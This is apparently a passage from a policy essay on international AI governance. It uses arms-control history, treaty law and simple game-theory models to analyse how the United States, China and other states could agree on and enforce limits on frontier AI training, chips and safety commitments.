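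But governments can agree on a rule without agreeing about the risk. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, offered far more to rich countries than to poor ones. Ozone loss was greater near the poles and did most harm to people with light skin, and developing countries had other priorities. Barrett explains that amendments in 1990 addressed this difference. Developing countries received compensation for the extra cost of complying, and those that stayed out faced trade restrictions. The treaty is now eliminating almost 100 ozone-damaging chemicals worldwide.

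Rivals can also cooperate on a shared danger. CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication* describes how the United States and the Soviet Union worked together against smallpox in the 1960s and 1970s, during the Cold War.

These cases are good evidence that a few leading states could persuade many others to accept common AI rules, even if the others cared less about catastrophe. They are weaker evidence that the leading states would accept such rules themselves. Neither superpower had to give up a weapon to fight smallpox, and no government expected ozone-damaging chemicals to give it a decisive military advantage. Money is unlikely to compensate the United States or China for giving up a technology that it thinks could decide a future war. Each would want the other to accept the same limit, and would want some way to check that the other was complying.

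## Can reciprocity hold when one violation may be irreversible?

No court could force the United States or China to keep to a limit on frontier training runs. Each would comply mainly because it expected the other to comply too, and to stop complying if it caught any cheating. *Trump, Reciprocity, and the Liberal International Order* (Peeler, 2018) explains that this kind of reciprocity, as Keohane defines it, has two elements: equivalence, meaning that each side gives roughly as much as it gets, and contingency, meaning that each side's behaviour depends on what the other did before.

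Specific reciprocity between named partners applies both elements strictly, while diffuse reciprocity across a group applies them more loosely. Keohane based this distinction on the difference between economic and social exchange. Buyers and sellers specify exactly what they will exchange and need little trust. Friends do favours without keeping accounts because they share a general sense of obligation.

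Keohane thought specific reciprocity suited most of world politics, where governments feel little obligation to one another but can still gain by cooperating. However, partners may disagree about what counts as equal, and retaliation can turn into a feud. In a large group, it may be unclear who should punish a violator. Diffuse reciprocity can support cooperation among many states without constant bargaining, but it needs stronger norms and lets states that give little exploit those that give a lot. Keohane concluded in the abstract of his 1986 International Organization article that neither form was a perfect formula for cooperation, but that some trade institutions captured benefits of both.

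In both forms of reciprocity, a state complies today because it wants its partners' cooperation later. Under diffuse reciprocity, it may have to wait a long time for its share of the benefits. If a single violation could give one state permanent dominance, or destroy everyone, the victims might never get a chance to respond.

### How New START unravelled

New START, which limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia from 2011 to 2026, is a clear case of specific reciprocity. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, each country could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers, and make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. Each could have no more than 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not, so that neither side could keep a large reserve for a sudden expansion.

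Even these equal limits involved some compromise over counting. Each heavy bomber counted as one warhead, although it could carry 16 to 20, because both countries normally kept their bombs in storage and inspectors would have found none on the aircraft. Ruggie notes that bilateral balancing requires a balance that both parties accept, which need not be equal.

The two governments halted inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic. The United States tried to restart them in late 2022, but Russia refused. According to NTI, a nuclear security nonprofit, President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine and other Western actions. Russia promised to stay within the treaty's main limits but stopped taking part in verification.

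The United States then withdrew much of its cooperation. It stopped the twice-yearly exchange of data in March. From 1 June it also stopped allowing inspections on its territory and withheld day-to-day notifications about its weapons and data from missile tests, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*. But it designed these measures to be reversible, and it continued to observe the main limits. The response therefore combined what Peeler calls negative reciprocity, answering a violation with a violation, and positive reciprocity, continuing to comply in the hope of bringing the other side back.

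In September 2025 Russia offered to observe New START's limits for another year after the treaty ended. The United States did not reply, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. That left the two countries with no legally binding limits on deploying strategic nuclear weapons (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*).

New START offers mixed evidence about whether reciprocity could hold in an AI treaty. Its main limits outlasted its inspections by several years, judging by both governments' public commitments. But a few dozen hidden warheads would not have let either country escape retaliation, so the other had time to withdraw its cooperation gradually. A secret training run might not leave as much time. The treaty's collapse also began with a dispute over the war in Ukraine, which was unrelated to warhead counts. An AI treaty between the United States and China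 would be similarly vulnerable to disputes over Taiwan or trade.

### A game that one side can end

A simple game can show how irreversibility changes the incentive to cheat. Suppose two states decide each year whether to respect a limit on training runs. If both respect it, each gets a payoff of 3 that year. If one cheats while the other complies, the cheater gets 5 that year. The other state then abandons the limit permanently, and both get 1 a year from the next year on. Each state has a discount factor of 0.9, meaning it values a payoff next year at 0.9 times the same payoff now.

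If both states respect the limit forever, the value to each is:

3 + (0.9 × 3) + (0.9² × 3) + … = 3 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 30

Permanent mutual defection is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 10, from the year it starts. A state that cheats now therefore gets:

5 + (0.9 × 10) = 14

Restraint is worth more than twice as much as cheating, and it would remain the better choice at any discount factor above 0.5. At a discount factor of 0.9, a state would have to cheat undetected for seven years before cheating became the better choice.

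Now suppose that cheating also has a 0.3 probability of ending the game after the first year, perhaps because the cheater develops an AI system that no rival can match. Let V stand for the value of everything that follows. Cheating is now worth:

5 + 0.9 × (0.3 × V + 0.7 × 10)

If the winner's prize is worth 100, cheating is worth 38.3, more than the 30 from restraint, so the agreement fails. If the game instead ends in a catastrophe worth −100, cheating is worth −15.7 and the agreement holds. The yearly payoffs, discount factor and probability of an ending are the same in both cases.

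A government therefore has reason to cheat if it believes the prize is worth more than about 69. If it expected either complete victory, worth 100, or complete catastrophe, worth −100, it would need to be about 85% confident of victory before it cheated. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that a moderate fear of losing control could support an agreement even when the prize for winning was very large.

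The two governments may hold different beliefs. If China expected a catastrophe and the United States expected a prize, China would want to keep the agreement and the United States would want to cheat. Trump's public dismissal of extinction fears suggests that he is more optimistic than many researchers. Even two cautious governments could fail to keep the agreement if each thought the other was reckless, because a state that expected its rival to race anyway might race too, believing it would be more careful. Governments therefore have a practical reason to discuss evidence about loss of control before they negotiate limits.

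Reciprocity could also fail early if both sides knew when it would end. Keohane notes an old result in game theory that in a prisoners' dilemma with a known last round, neither player has a reason to cooperate in that round, since the other cannot punish a defection afterwards. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it either, and so on back to the first round. If Washington and Beijing were both certain that a decisive AI system would arrive in 2030, for example, their agreement could fail long before then. But Keohane adds that the result depends heavily on perfect information. Even a little uncertainty, when one player knows something the other doesn't, can make reciprocity rational again.

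### Would the leading state join?

Aarne and Petrie (2025) model the same problem differently in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They study security devices on AI chips that could block forbidden uses or let a state prove how it had used the chips. In their model, two powers already have a treaty, and each can comply with it or secretly violate it. Once one discovers that the other has violated the treaty, it abandons the treaty too, and an unrestricted race begins.

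They give mutual compliance a value of 1. Winning the race is worth U(W), and both losing it and suffering a catastrophe are worth 0. P(doom) is the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides. P(W | D) is the probability that the first state to violate the treaty would win the race. The treaty is stable if violating it is worth less than complying:

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1

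In Aarne and Petrie's main example, winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%. They base the risk partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie assume the risk would be higher without international coordination. With these values, neither state would gain by cheating unless its chance of winning was above 74%. They think a system that detected violations quickly could keep that chance closer to 50%.

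Applying their condition to other values shows how sensitive this result is:

| Value of winning, if compliance is worth 1 | Risk of catastrophe in a race | Chance of winning above which cheating pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |

If winning is worth three times as much as compliance and the risk is 10%, even a state with an equal chance of winning would want to cheat. A similar concern applies to the repeated game, where the prize of 100 is more than three times the value of restraint.

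A high enough risk of catastrophe makes the treaty stable even if the cheater is sure to win the race. Aarne and Petrie give this threshold as 1 ÷ U(W), but the correct threshold under their own condition is 1 − 1 ÷ U(W). The difference matters when the prize is large. If winning is worth 4, the risk must exceed 75%, not the 25% their formula gives.

Most of their analysis concerns staying in a treaty, but they also consider joining one. The state that is ahead has less reason to join because it is more likely to win the race. They suggest that a leader with an 80% chance of winning could still find the treaty worthwhile. In their main example, however, that leader would narrowly prefer to race, because racing is worth 1.08 to it (1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8) and the treaty is worth 1. It would join if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above about 17%, or if the other state offered enough to raise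 the treaty's value to the leader above 1.08.

With a 20% chance of winning, racing is worth only 0.27 to the state that is behind, compared with 1 under the treaty, so it could make concessions and still benefit. Aarne and Petrie suggest that it could offer them to the leader. This favours a bilateral bargain, at least at first, since two states can tailor the concessions to their own situation. But the leader might ask for things that the other government could never accept, such as a permanent limit on its own military AI.

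The model treats defeat by a rival as equal to a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie concede that this is unrealistic, because states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. Giving defeat a value of 0.3 lowers the threshold in their main example from 74% to about 68%, so cheating becomes a little more attractive. The model also leaves out the possibility that a state with a large lead could slow down and spend more on safety, which would reduce its own risk and make leaving the treaty more tempting.

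The design of the chips also affects stability. If the chips only help states detect violations, every party still has a large amount of unrestricted computing power, and a very fast race could start if the treaty collapsed. Chips that block forbidden training would prevent most violations, but a state that secretly found a way around the block could gain a larger lead, since its rivals' chips would still block that training.

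Real treaties can also survive some violations. Aarne and Petrie assume in their model that any discovered violation ends the agreement, but they accept that states might rebuild trust after a small one. A government caught with a secret data centre could temporarily give inspectors more access to its other sites, although its rivals would still wonder what else it had hidden.

### What the law allows after a breach

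The law of treaties also provides for reciprocity. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, a material breach is either an unjustified repudiation of a treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. A training run far above an agreed compute threshold would almost certainly qualify, but a late report about a small data centre probably would not.

When one party to a bilateral treaty commits a material breach, the other can suspend all or part of the treaty instead of ending it.

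The rules for a multilateral treaty protect the parties still complying with it. Suppose China committed a material breach of an AI treaty with the United States, France and Japan. The other three parties could unanimously agree to suspend or terminate the treaty, either with China alone or for everyone. If the breach especially affected Japan, Japan could suspend the treaty on its own, but only with China, and would still owe its obligations to France and the United States.

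That would make little sense for a limit on training runs. Japan cannot exceed the limit in relation to China while respecting it in relation to France, because the same training run would break the limit for both. Article 60 has a separate rule for treaties in which a material breach by one party radically changes the position of every party. Any party other than the violator may then suspend the treaty with respect to itself, without the others' agreement. The lawyers who drafted the rule had disarmament treaties in mind.

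A strict limit on frontier training would probably belong in this category, since one state's violation could remove every other state's reason for holding back. The category fits Ruggie's idea of indivisibility, because a breach by one party matters to all, but it also makes the treaty fragile. If China violated the limit, the United States could suspend its own obligations even if France and Japan wanted it to keep complying, and the race the treaty was meant to prevent could resume. Duties to share testing methods are different, because one country's failure to share would not usually give every other country a reason to stop.

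Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets the parties write their own rules for responding to a breach. They might need to, because the convention's general procedure requires a state to notify the other parties and normally wait at least three months before suspending a treaty. The wait can be shorter in cases of special urgency, which the convention does not define. Some draft AI treaties instead authorise protective actions against a suspected violator.

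China is a party to the Vienna Convention. The United States has signed but not ratified it, although it accepts many of the convention's rules as customary international law, which binds states without a treaty.

Russia and the United States interpreted the same events under New START differently. Russia said it had suspended the treaty. The US Department of State's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) called the suspension legally invalid and said Russia was still bound by the treaty and violating it. It described the American measures as lawful countermeasures, which are otherwise illegal acts that a state takes in response to another's violation, to induce it to comply again. Countermeasures leave the treaty in force. This worked as a legal position, but it did not bring Russian inspections back.

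Suspending a treaty releases the victim from its duties under it, and countermeasures put pressure on the violator, but neither undoes a violation such as a completed training run.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a different response, arguing that states can deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. A government might begin with espionage and covert cyberattacks on a training run. If these failed, it could attack the data centre or its power supply. The paper calls this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, and argues that the leading powers are already in this position.

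The proposal's one clear advantage over ordinary reciprocity is that a state can act before the violation is complete. In the repeated game, sabotage that succeeded half the time would cut a cheater's probability of winning the prize from 0.3 to 0.15. With a prize of 100, cheating would then be worth about 26, and restraint would hold again. With a prize of 200, it would be worth about 40, and restraint would fail. So the threat of sabotage can help, but restraint still depends on what governments believe the prize is worth.

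Critics including Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND doubt that nuclear deterrence is a good model for AI. A nuclear attack would be hard to miss, and a surviving submarine could retaliate afterwards. A government trying to stop an AI project would have to notice it in time, judge correctly that it was dangerous, and find the right target. Work on algorithms may leave few signs. A developer could also spread training over several sites or copy a model's weights to another country, so destroying one building might only delay the project.

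The threat could also make a crisis worse. Governments that expected sabotage would have a reason to hide their data centres or protect them with air defences, and their rivals would then have a reason to strike earlier. The two sides might disagree about which projects justified an attack. A missile strike on Chinese or American territory could start a war between nuclear powers, so a government might not believe the threat.

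Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recognise some of these dangers. They recommend that states build large data centres away from cities, communicate clearly about how they would escalate, and make their AI projects more transparent, possibly through inspections. These steps would require much of the cooperation that a treaty needs. Sabotage is therefore more plausible as a last resort to back up an agreed limit than as a replacement for one. Cyberattacks are more credible than missiles. Sabotage is also mainly an option for great powers. Brazil or Kenya could suffer as much as any other country if the United States or China lost control of an AI system, but neither could credibly threaten to stop the training run.

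## When is one treaty for many states better than separate deals?

Governments that want others to join an AI treaty may have to offer something in return, such as chips, money or military protection. They can offer every state the same terms in one treaty, or bargain with each state separately. Thompson and Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* compares what governments must give up under each method.

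In Thompson and Verdier's model, one state, the founder, organises an agreement and offers other states inducements to join. They can only accept or reject its offer. Compliance is more burdensome for some states than for others, so some need larger inducements. Under a uniform treaty, the founder must offer every member as much as the most reluctant one demands. The other members would have joined for less, and Thompson and Verdier call the excess they receive the member surplus.

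Separate deals avoid this waste, because the founder can pay each state only what it needs. But the founder has to negotiate, monitor and enforce many agreements instead of one, which raises what economists call transaction costs.

### An example with ten states

Suppose a founder wants ten states to join. Eight need an inducement worth 1, one needs 5 and one needs 12. Each deal costs t to negotiate and maintain, however many parties it has.

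A uniform treaty must pay each of the ten states 12, so it costs 120 + t. The states need only 25 in total, so the member surplus is 95. Ten separate deals cost 25 + 10t. The founder could also combine a treaty with side deals. Offering everyone 1 in the treaty and giving the two reluctant states another 4 and 11 in side deals costs 25 + 3t. Offering everyone 5 and giving the most reluctant state another 7 costs 57 + 2t.

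| Method | Cost | If t = 2 | If t = 40 | If t = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform treaty | 120 + t | 122 | 160 | 200 |
| Ten separate deals | 25 + 10t | 45 | 425 | 825 |
| Treaty offering 1, two side deals | 25 + 3t | 31 | 145 | 265 |
| Treaty offering 5, one side deal | 57 + 2t | 61 | 137 | 217 |

The treaty with two side deals is cheapest when t is below 32. When t is between 32 and 63, the founder spends least by raising the general offer to 5 and making one side deal. The uniform treaty is cheapest only when t is above 63. Ten separate deals are never cheapest in this example, because eight of the states want the same thing and a treaty can give it to them without overpaying anyone. If the ten states instead needed 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, separate deals would be cheapest whenever t was below 1.

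This comparison assumes that every deal takes the same effort to negotiate, but ten governments probably take longer to agree on a text than two. Even so, the treaty with two side deals would take less effort than ten separate deals as long as the treaty itself took less than eight times the effort of a two-state deal.

The founder can also leave a state out. If the state that needs 12 has its own side deal, excluding it saves 12 + t. Excluding it from the uniform treaty saves 75, because the founder no longer has to give the other nine states 12 each. If the founder uses the cheapest method in each case, it should exclude this state when its membership is worth less than 14 for t = 2, 52 for t = 40, or 75 for t = 80. Thompson and Verdier accordingly expect the most exclusion where the member surplus and transaction costs are both high.

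The comparison so far assumes that the founder knows what each state needs. In practice, a government that expects a tailored offer has a reason to exaggerate its needs. If all ten states claimed to need 12, separate deals would cost 120 + 10t and save nothing on inducements. A founder that cannot tell which states are exaggerating does better to make them all the same offer and see who joins. With AI, a government could easily overstate how much it would lose from a limit on training, because nobody knows how much future models will be worth.

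### Investment, human rights, climate and trade

Thompson and Verdier illustrate the model with four areas of international law. They estimate the member surplus by multiplying how much compliance costs differ between states by how much each state's behaviour harms others. If either factor is close to zero, so is the surplus.

Protecting human rights would burden a repressive government far more than a liberal democracy. But Thompson and Verdier judge that abuses in one country do little direct harm to others, so the founding states were unwilling to offer much in return for better behaviour. The surplus was therefore small, and states wrote broad multilateral treaties. Foreign investment is the opposite case. Host countries differ widely and their policies affect one another, but separate treaties take little effort to negotiate and monitor because governments start from standard texts and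 the companies affected notice violations themselves.

Climate and trade both have a high surplus and high transaction costs, and states have combined common rules with tailored terms in each. Trading states added bilateral and regional agreements to the rules they all shared. For climate, states tailored the terms within a single treaty, the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which gave rich countries different emissions targets. The European Union also let Japan, Canada and Russia count additional carbon sinks towards their targets, and all three ratified the treaty. Even so, only 38 countries accepted binding targets.

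These cases illustrate the model but don't strictly test it. Thompson and Verdier assigned the ratings themselves and concede that transaction costs are very hard to measure. The model also predicts high exclusion in trade, yet more than three-quarters of all states eventually joined.

A limit on frontier training runs would probably rate high on both measures. It would burden the United States and China heavily and most other countries hardly at all, while a violation could harm everyone. Monitoring would be difficult, and some parties would be tempted to cheat. If the model holds for AI, founders should write a common treaty, add side deals for a few states, and leave out the states that are hardest to accommodate.

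### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty gained its members

The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and requires its other members to go without them. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, divides those other members into three groups by what it took to win their agreement.

Mexico, Peru, Senegal and Morocco ratified quickly. They were at peace with their neighbours, and the treaty's standard benefits, such as access to civilian nuclear technology, were enough for them.

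Other countries needed a promise or a threat from a superpower as well. When South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could have separated plutonium for a bomb, the United States threatened to stop supplying a reactor under construction there and promised to keep its military presence in the country. The sale did not go ahead.

A few countries wanted more than the founders of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were willing to offer. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea joined but later renounced the treaty. India would join only if the nuclear powers disarmed. They could not have done so without weakening the protection they had promised their allies, which might then have wanted nuclear weapons of their own.

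Verdier models proliferation as a series of local arms races, each between two neighbours. In his notation, z is the intensity of their rivalry and c is the cost of building nuclear weapons. If both countries arm, each gets −c. If only one arms, it gets z − c and its neighbour gets −z. The founders offer a reward a for joining and threaten a penalty d for staying out. A country whose neighbour has armed will join only if:

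−z + a ≥ −c − d, which means a ≥ z − c − d

The condition is the same if the neighbour has joined and disarmed. With a rivalry of 10, a building cost of 4 and a penalty of 2, the reward must be at least 4. If the rivalry rises to 20, the reward must be at least 14.

Members must also have a reason to comply once they have joined. If q is the chance that a cheat goes undetected and s is the penalty for getting caught, a member will comply only if:

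a + s ≥ (z − c) ÷ (1 − q)

With the original rivalry of 10, the penalty for cheating and the reward must add up to at least 12 if half of all cheats go undetected, and to at least 60 if nine in ten do. Poor verification therefore means that every member requires larger rewards or penalties, and Verdier expects founders to respond by excluding more states.

To test the theory, Verdier studied when countries ratified the treaty. His statistical models cover 142 to 157 countries, excluding the five recognised nuclear powers. At any given time, a country with a long-running military rivalry was 41% less likely to ratify than a similar country without one. A superpower's promise to defend a country raised that country's ratification rate by 71%.

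The evidence on defence guarantees has weaknesses. In Verdier's first model, neither hostility with neighbours nor a guarantee had a statistically significant effect. The guarantee became significant once he allowed for the Rio Pact, a defence treaty between the United States and Latin American countries. Its members were slower than others to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which he could not readily explain. He also counts NATO's protection as a bilateral inducement, although NATO is largely multilateral by Ruggie's definition and had protected its members for years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed. The study is good evidence that protection helped countries forgo nuclear weapons, but weaker evidence that tailored deals brought them into the treaty.

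Verdier also found that countries ratified at about half the usual rate between 1977 and 1991. In those years the main exporters of nuclear technology disagreed over what to sell, and the group they had set up to control exports did not meet for thirteen years. A country outside the treaty could more easily find a seller, so it lost less by staying out.

### When members gain by cheating

Martin (1992), in *Interests, power, and multilateralism*, argues that the choice of form depends on the kind of problem states face. She expects multilateral arrangements to work well for coordination problems, such as choosing a common format for reporting AI incidents, but badly for collaboration problems, where each state gains by cheating, as it might under a limit on frontier training runs.

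The Non-Proliferation Treaty seems to contradict her, since almost every country has joined it and the arms races Verdier describes are collaboration problems. Verdier also rejects the idea that enforcement is naturally bilateral. A country that responded to its neighbour's bomb by building its own would only add to proliferation, so exporters have to punish violators as a group.

The two arguments conflict less than this suggests because they apply to different situations. In Verdier's model, the founders are not part of the local rivalries and are strong enough to reward or punish both sides. Martin's warning applies to states with no stronger outside power to do this. For AI, the United States and China might act as founders for two smaller rivals, but in their own rivalry no third state could reward or threaten them enough.

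Martin also expects multilateral arrangements to attract powerful states more when those states care more about the future, and to survive changes in the balance of power better than hierarchical arrangements do. AI could change that balance quickly. A government that leads today but doubts it will still lead in ten years has some reason to prefer general rules to terms that depend on its strength.

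### Deep treaties and broad ones

A treaty's depth is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argue that compliance is often high because governments write shallow treaties, which require little of them. A cap on training runs would likewise require little of countries without frontier developers.

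The same three political scientists later studied how multilateral organisations grow, in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998). Many start with far fewer members than their designers eventually hope to include. One reason to start small is that a large membership makes enforcement difficult unless the treaty is shallow enough to suit the most reluctant states. Founders may have to choose between a deep treaty with few members and a shallow one with many.

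Scott Barrett's reply is that a treaty's founders can change what states gain by joining. *Environment and Statecraft* (Barrett 2005) argues that a treaty should give countries a reason to join and comply, not just tell them what to do. In Thompson and Verdier's summary of his view, a treaty can attract every state if its members want to lower their own costs by bringing in others, and if side payments share the burden more fairly. The Montreal Protocol's compensation and trade restrictions worked along these lines. A limit on AI training could meet the first condition, because the United States would give up less by complying if no rival outside the treaty could overtake it.

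Evidence from more than 200 global environmental treaties partly supports Barrett. In *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* (2013), Bernauer, Kalbhenn, Koubi and colleagues found that specific obligations reduced participation but that monitoring and enforcement provisions did not. Treaties that offered assistance attracted more members, and those with procedures for settling disputes tended to as well. The monitoring result may not carry over to AI, since a government has more to hide in a data centre with military uses than in a pollution report. A compute threshold is also a very specific obligation, the kind that reduced participation in the environmental treaties.

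Bernauer and colleagues also cite work by Michael Gilligan, who showed in 2004 that the trade-off between depth and breadth arises only when all members must set their policy at the same level. This suggests that AI treaties could vary some duties by country, such as how much each pays towards inspections. Varying the limit on training would be riskier, because if training above some level could cause a catastrophe anywhere, exempting one reluctant country would leave everyone exposed.

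### A founder that cannot pay

Several of the model's assumptions do not fit AI. Thompson and Verdier assume that the founder never runs out of money and that some payment would persuade any state. The second assumption is plausible for a country with little AI industry, which might join in return for computing power or help with security. But paying in chips would be risky, because they would also make the country better able to break the limit. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's founders took a similar risk by offering civilian nuclear technology, and Verdier names Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea as members that later cheated.

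The United States and China are a harder case, because neither is likely to sell what it regards as a decisive military advantage. *Coasian Bargaining in World Politics*, by Kennard, Krainin and Ramsay, shows that cooperation is generally inefficient when states cannot compensate one another. A well-run international body could lower transaction costs by making it easier for the two governments to talk, but it could not give either of them a payment they would accept.

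The case for excluding states also weakens. In Thompson and Verdier's model, each member is worth a fixed amount to the founder, whatever the others do, so the founder can drop the most expensive state and keep the full value of the rest. Under a limit on frontier training, the most expensive states would be the ones that could exceed it. If the risk is what Barrett calls a weakest-link problem, one capable state outside the treaty could cancel much of the benefit the founder had paid for.

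Thompson and Verdier also assume that no state cheats after signing, although cheating is the central worry about a training limit. Verdier's nuclear model does include cheating. In both models, the founder cannot make one state's deal depend on whether others accept theirs, but many multilateral treaties take effect only after a minimum number of states have joined. Such a clause could be useful for AI because Japan, for example, might accept a burdensome limit only if it also bound the United States and China. A single treaty could set that condition for everyone.

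The most clearly false assumption is that several founders act as one. It was not fully true even for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted fewer nuclear powers, and neither had to give up its own weapons, but they still let other interests interfere. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States took a softer line on exports of nuclear fuel to India and Pakistan and continued military aid to Pakistan until 1990.

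The two main founders of an AI treaty, the United States and China, would have to restrain themselves as well as everyone else, while competing for the same partners. If the United States threatened to withhold chips from a country that refused to join, China could offer its own, much as rival exporters undercut nuclear export controls.

Even two founders that wanted the same treaty could fail to pay for it. In the example with ten states, the cheapest method costs 31 when t is 2. If the treaty were worth 20 each to the United States and China, its combined value of 40 would exceed the cost, but neither would pay for it alone. They would have to agree on how to divide the cost, and each would suspect the other of using side deals to buy allies as well as compliance.

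## Which AI safety commitments need many states?

Two states can make some AI safety commitments work on their own, but other commitments fail if one capable state or one important supplier stays out. A commitment needs the states that can cause the harm, since only they have to hold back. It also needs any state where someone could undo the benefit. A ban on publishing dangerous models, for example, achieves little if a developer in another country publishes one. If the parties want to control a resource, they need the states that hold it. A treaty on chip-making machines needs the Netherlands, whatever its own AI ambitions, because a Dutch company makes the most advanced ones. Enforcement may also require more states to join, because an embargo fails if a rival supplier ignores it.

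*What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare et al., 2024) uses different criteria: whether harm crosses borders, whether companies can escape rules by moving, whether governments differ in their ability to regulate, and whether national rules need to be compatible. These criteria measure how much states would gain from common rules. A commitment can score highly on all four and still work between two states, though less well.

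The table gives the smallest membership with which each commitment could work in late 2026, and the form that suits it.

| Commitment | Who can cause the harm? | Can an outsider undo the benefit? | Who holds the resource? | Does enforcement need others? | Smallest membership | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Two rivals that misread an incident | No | Each government, if companies report to it | No | 2 | Bilateral |
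| Human control of nuclear use | Nine nuclear-armed states | Not between the parties | Each nuclear-armed state | No | 2 for one rivalry, 9 for all | Bilateral or small-group |
| Exchange of testing methods | States with frontier developers | No | Developers and testing institutes | No | 2 | Bilateral for sensitive tests, multilateral for procedures |
| Limits on frontier training runs | US and China now, many states later | Yes, with enough computing power | States with large data centres | Increasingly | 2 now, dozens later | Bilateral now, multilateral later |
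| Control of AI chips and chip-making machines | Any state that gets enough chips | Yes, if it is a supplier | US, Taiwan, Netherlands, South Korea, Japan, increasingly China | Yes | 5, or 6 with China | Small-group, under general rules |
| Security and release of model weights | Anyone with a copy | Yes | States that host strong developers | Yes | 2, plus any other host | Multilateral |
| Common risk thresholds and standards | Developers anywhere | Partly, if companies can move | Regulators of large markets | Yes, through market access | A few large markets | Multilateral |
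| Emergency help and benefit sharing | Any state that has an accident | No | States with experts, money and computing power | For emergencies, yes | 2, though many is far better | Multilateral for emergencies, either for benefits |

### Alerts and nuclear weapons

Two countries can agree to warn each other about AI incidents without any other country taking part. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company by accident, a message from Washington could stop Beijing from treating the intrusion as an attack. Bessent and He Lifeng set up their dialogue partly so that the two governments could notify each other of AI threats, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) lists incident reporting among the safer topics for the two countries to discuss because neither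 has to reveal how its models work. It adds that American officials could learn from China, where all three of the regulations on AI systems then in force required some form of reporting.

But a direct line between Washington and Beijing would not have included Australia in June 2026, when an OpenAI model entered Australia's health statistics service. If ten states each wanted a direct line to all the others, they would need 45 lines and 45 agreements about what to report. For nuclear safety, governments instead adopted a common convention in 1986, after the Chernobyl accident, that obliges a state to notify any country that a nuclear accident may affect. Dennis and colleagues also list incident monitoring among the areas where common rules would help most.

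Governments could share both alerts and detailed reports. An alert in the first hour after an incident could prevent a war between two states. Detailed reports, shared over the following months, would help every regulator learn which failures keep happening, and regulators would learn more with more contributors.

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and any of them could let software decide when to use them. Biden and Xi's 2024 promise to keep humans in control of that decision lowers the risk of war between the United States and China whatever Pakistan does. Two states are therefore enough for each rivalry, but covering every rivalry would take all nine. *'No winners in nuclear war'* (Hilotin, 2026) reports that Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen in November 2026, reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and pledged talks to reduce nuclear risks. A promise about AI among the same three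 would cover the largest arsenals.

*Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) recommends building on the 2024 promise through bilateral talks on military AI more generally. The United States has also tried a broad approach, with a political declaration on responsible military use of AI that 55 states have endorsed. There is a good case for a common rule on nuclear use. Each nuclear power would give up little by accepting one, since few leaders want a machine to decide for them whether to use nuclear weapons, and a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would hurt countries far from both. The rule's weakness is that outsiders cannot check what the software in a command bunker does, and adding parties would not make that possible.

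### Testing methods and common standards

Two governments can exchange testing methods without anyone else's help, but choosing what to exchange is difficult. RAND points out that a developer could use a test of a model's hacking ability to train the model to hack better. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that joint safety research could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up or expose secrets about other technology. A partner could also plant a hidden weakness in a shared tool.

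The same paper argues that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification research and written procedures than on evaluations or shared infrastructure. Written procedures mostly record what both sides already know. Methods for proving how much computation a training run used would reveal little about how to build a better model, though inspectors might learn something about a data centre's security.

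The Cold War offers a precedent for choosing partners one at a time. The United States gave the Soviet Union technology for permissive action links, which are locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. American officials were reluctant to share it with Pakistan because they feared Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it trusted the locks. RAND warns that AI safety methods could similarly encourage China to rely on AI in its military. Trump is also wary. After the September summit he said, "I'm not looking to open it up," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

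A test that only two governments have examined is less useful to the others, which have to decide whether to allow the same models into their markets. Governments could therefore open the general testing procedures to everyone and keep the tests for weapons-related abilities among a few trusted partners. Researchers already cooperate more freely than officials do. In 2017, China overtook Britain as the main source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, and it remained so until at least 2022.

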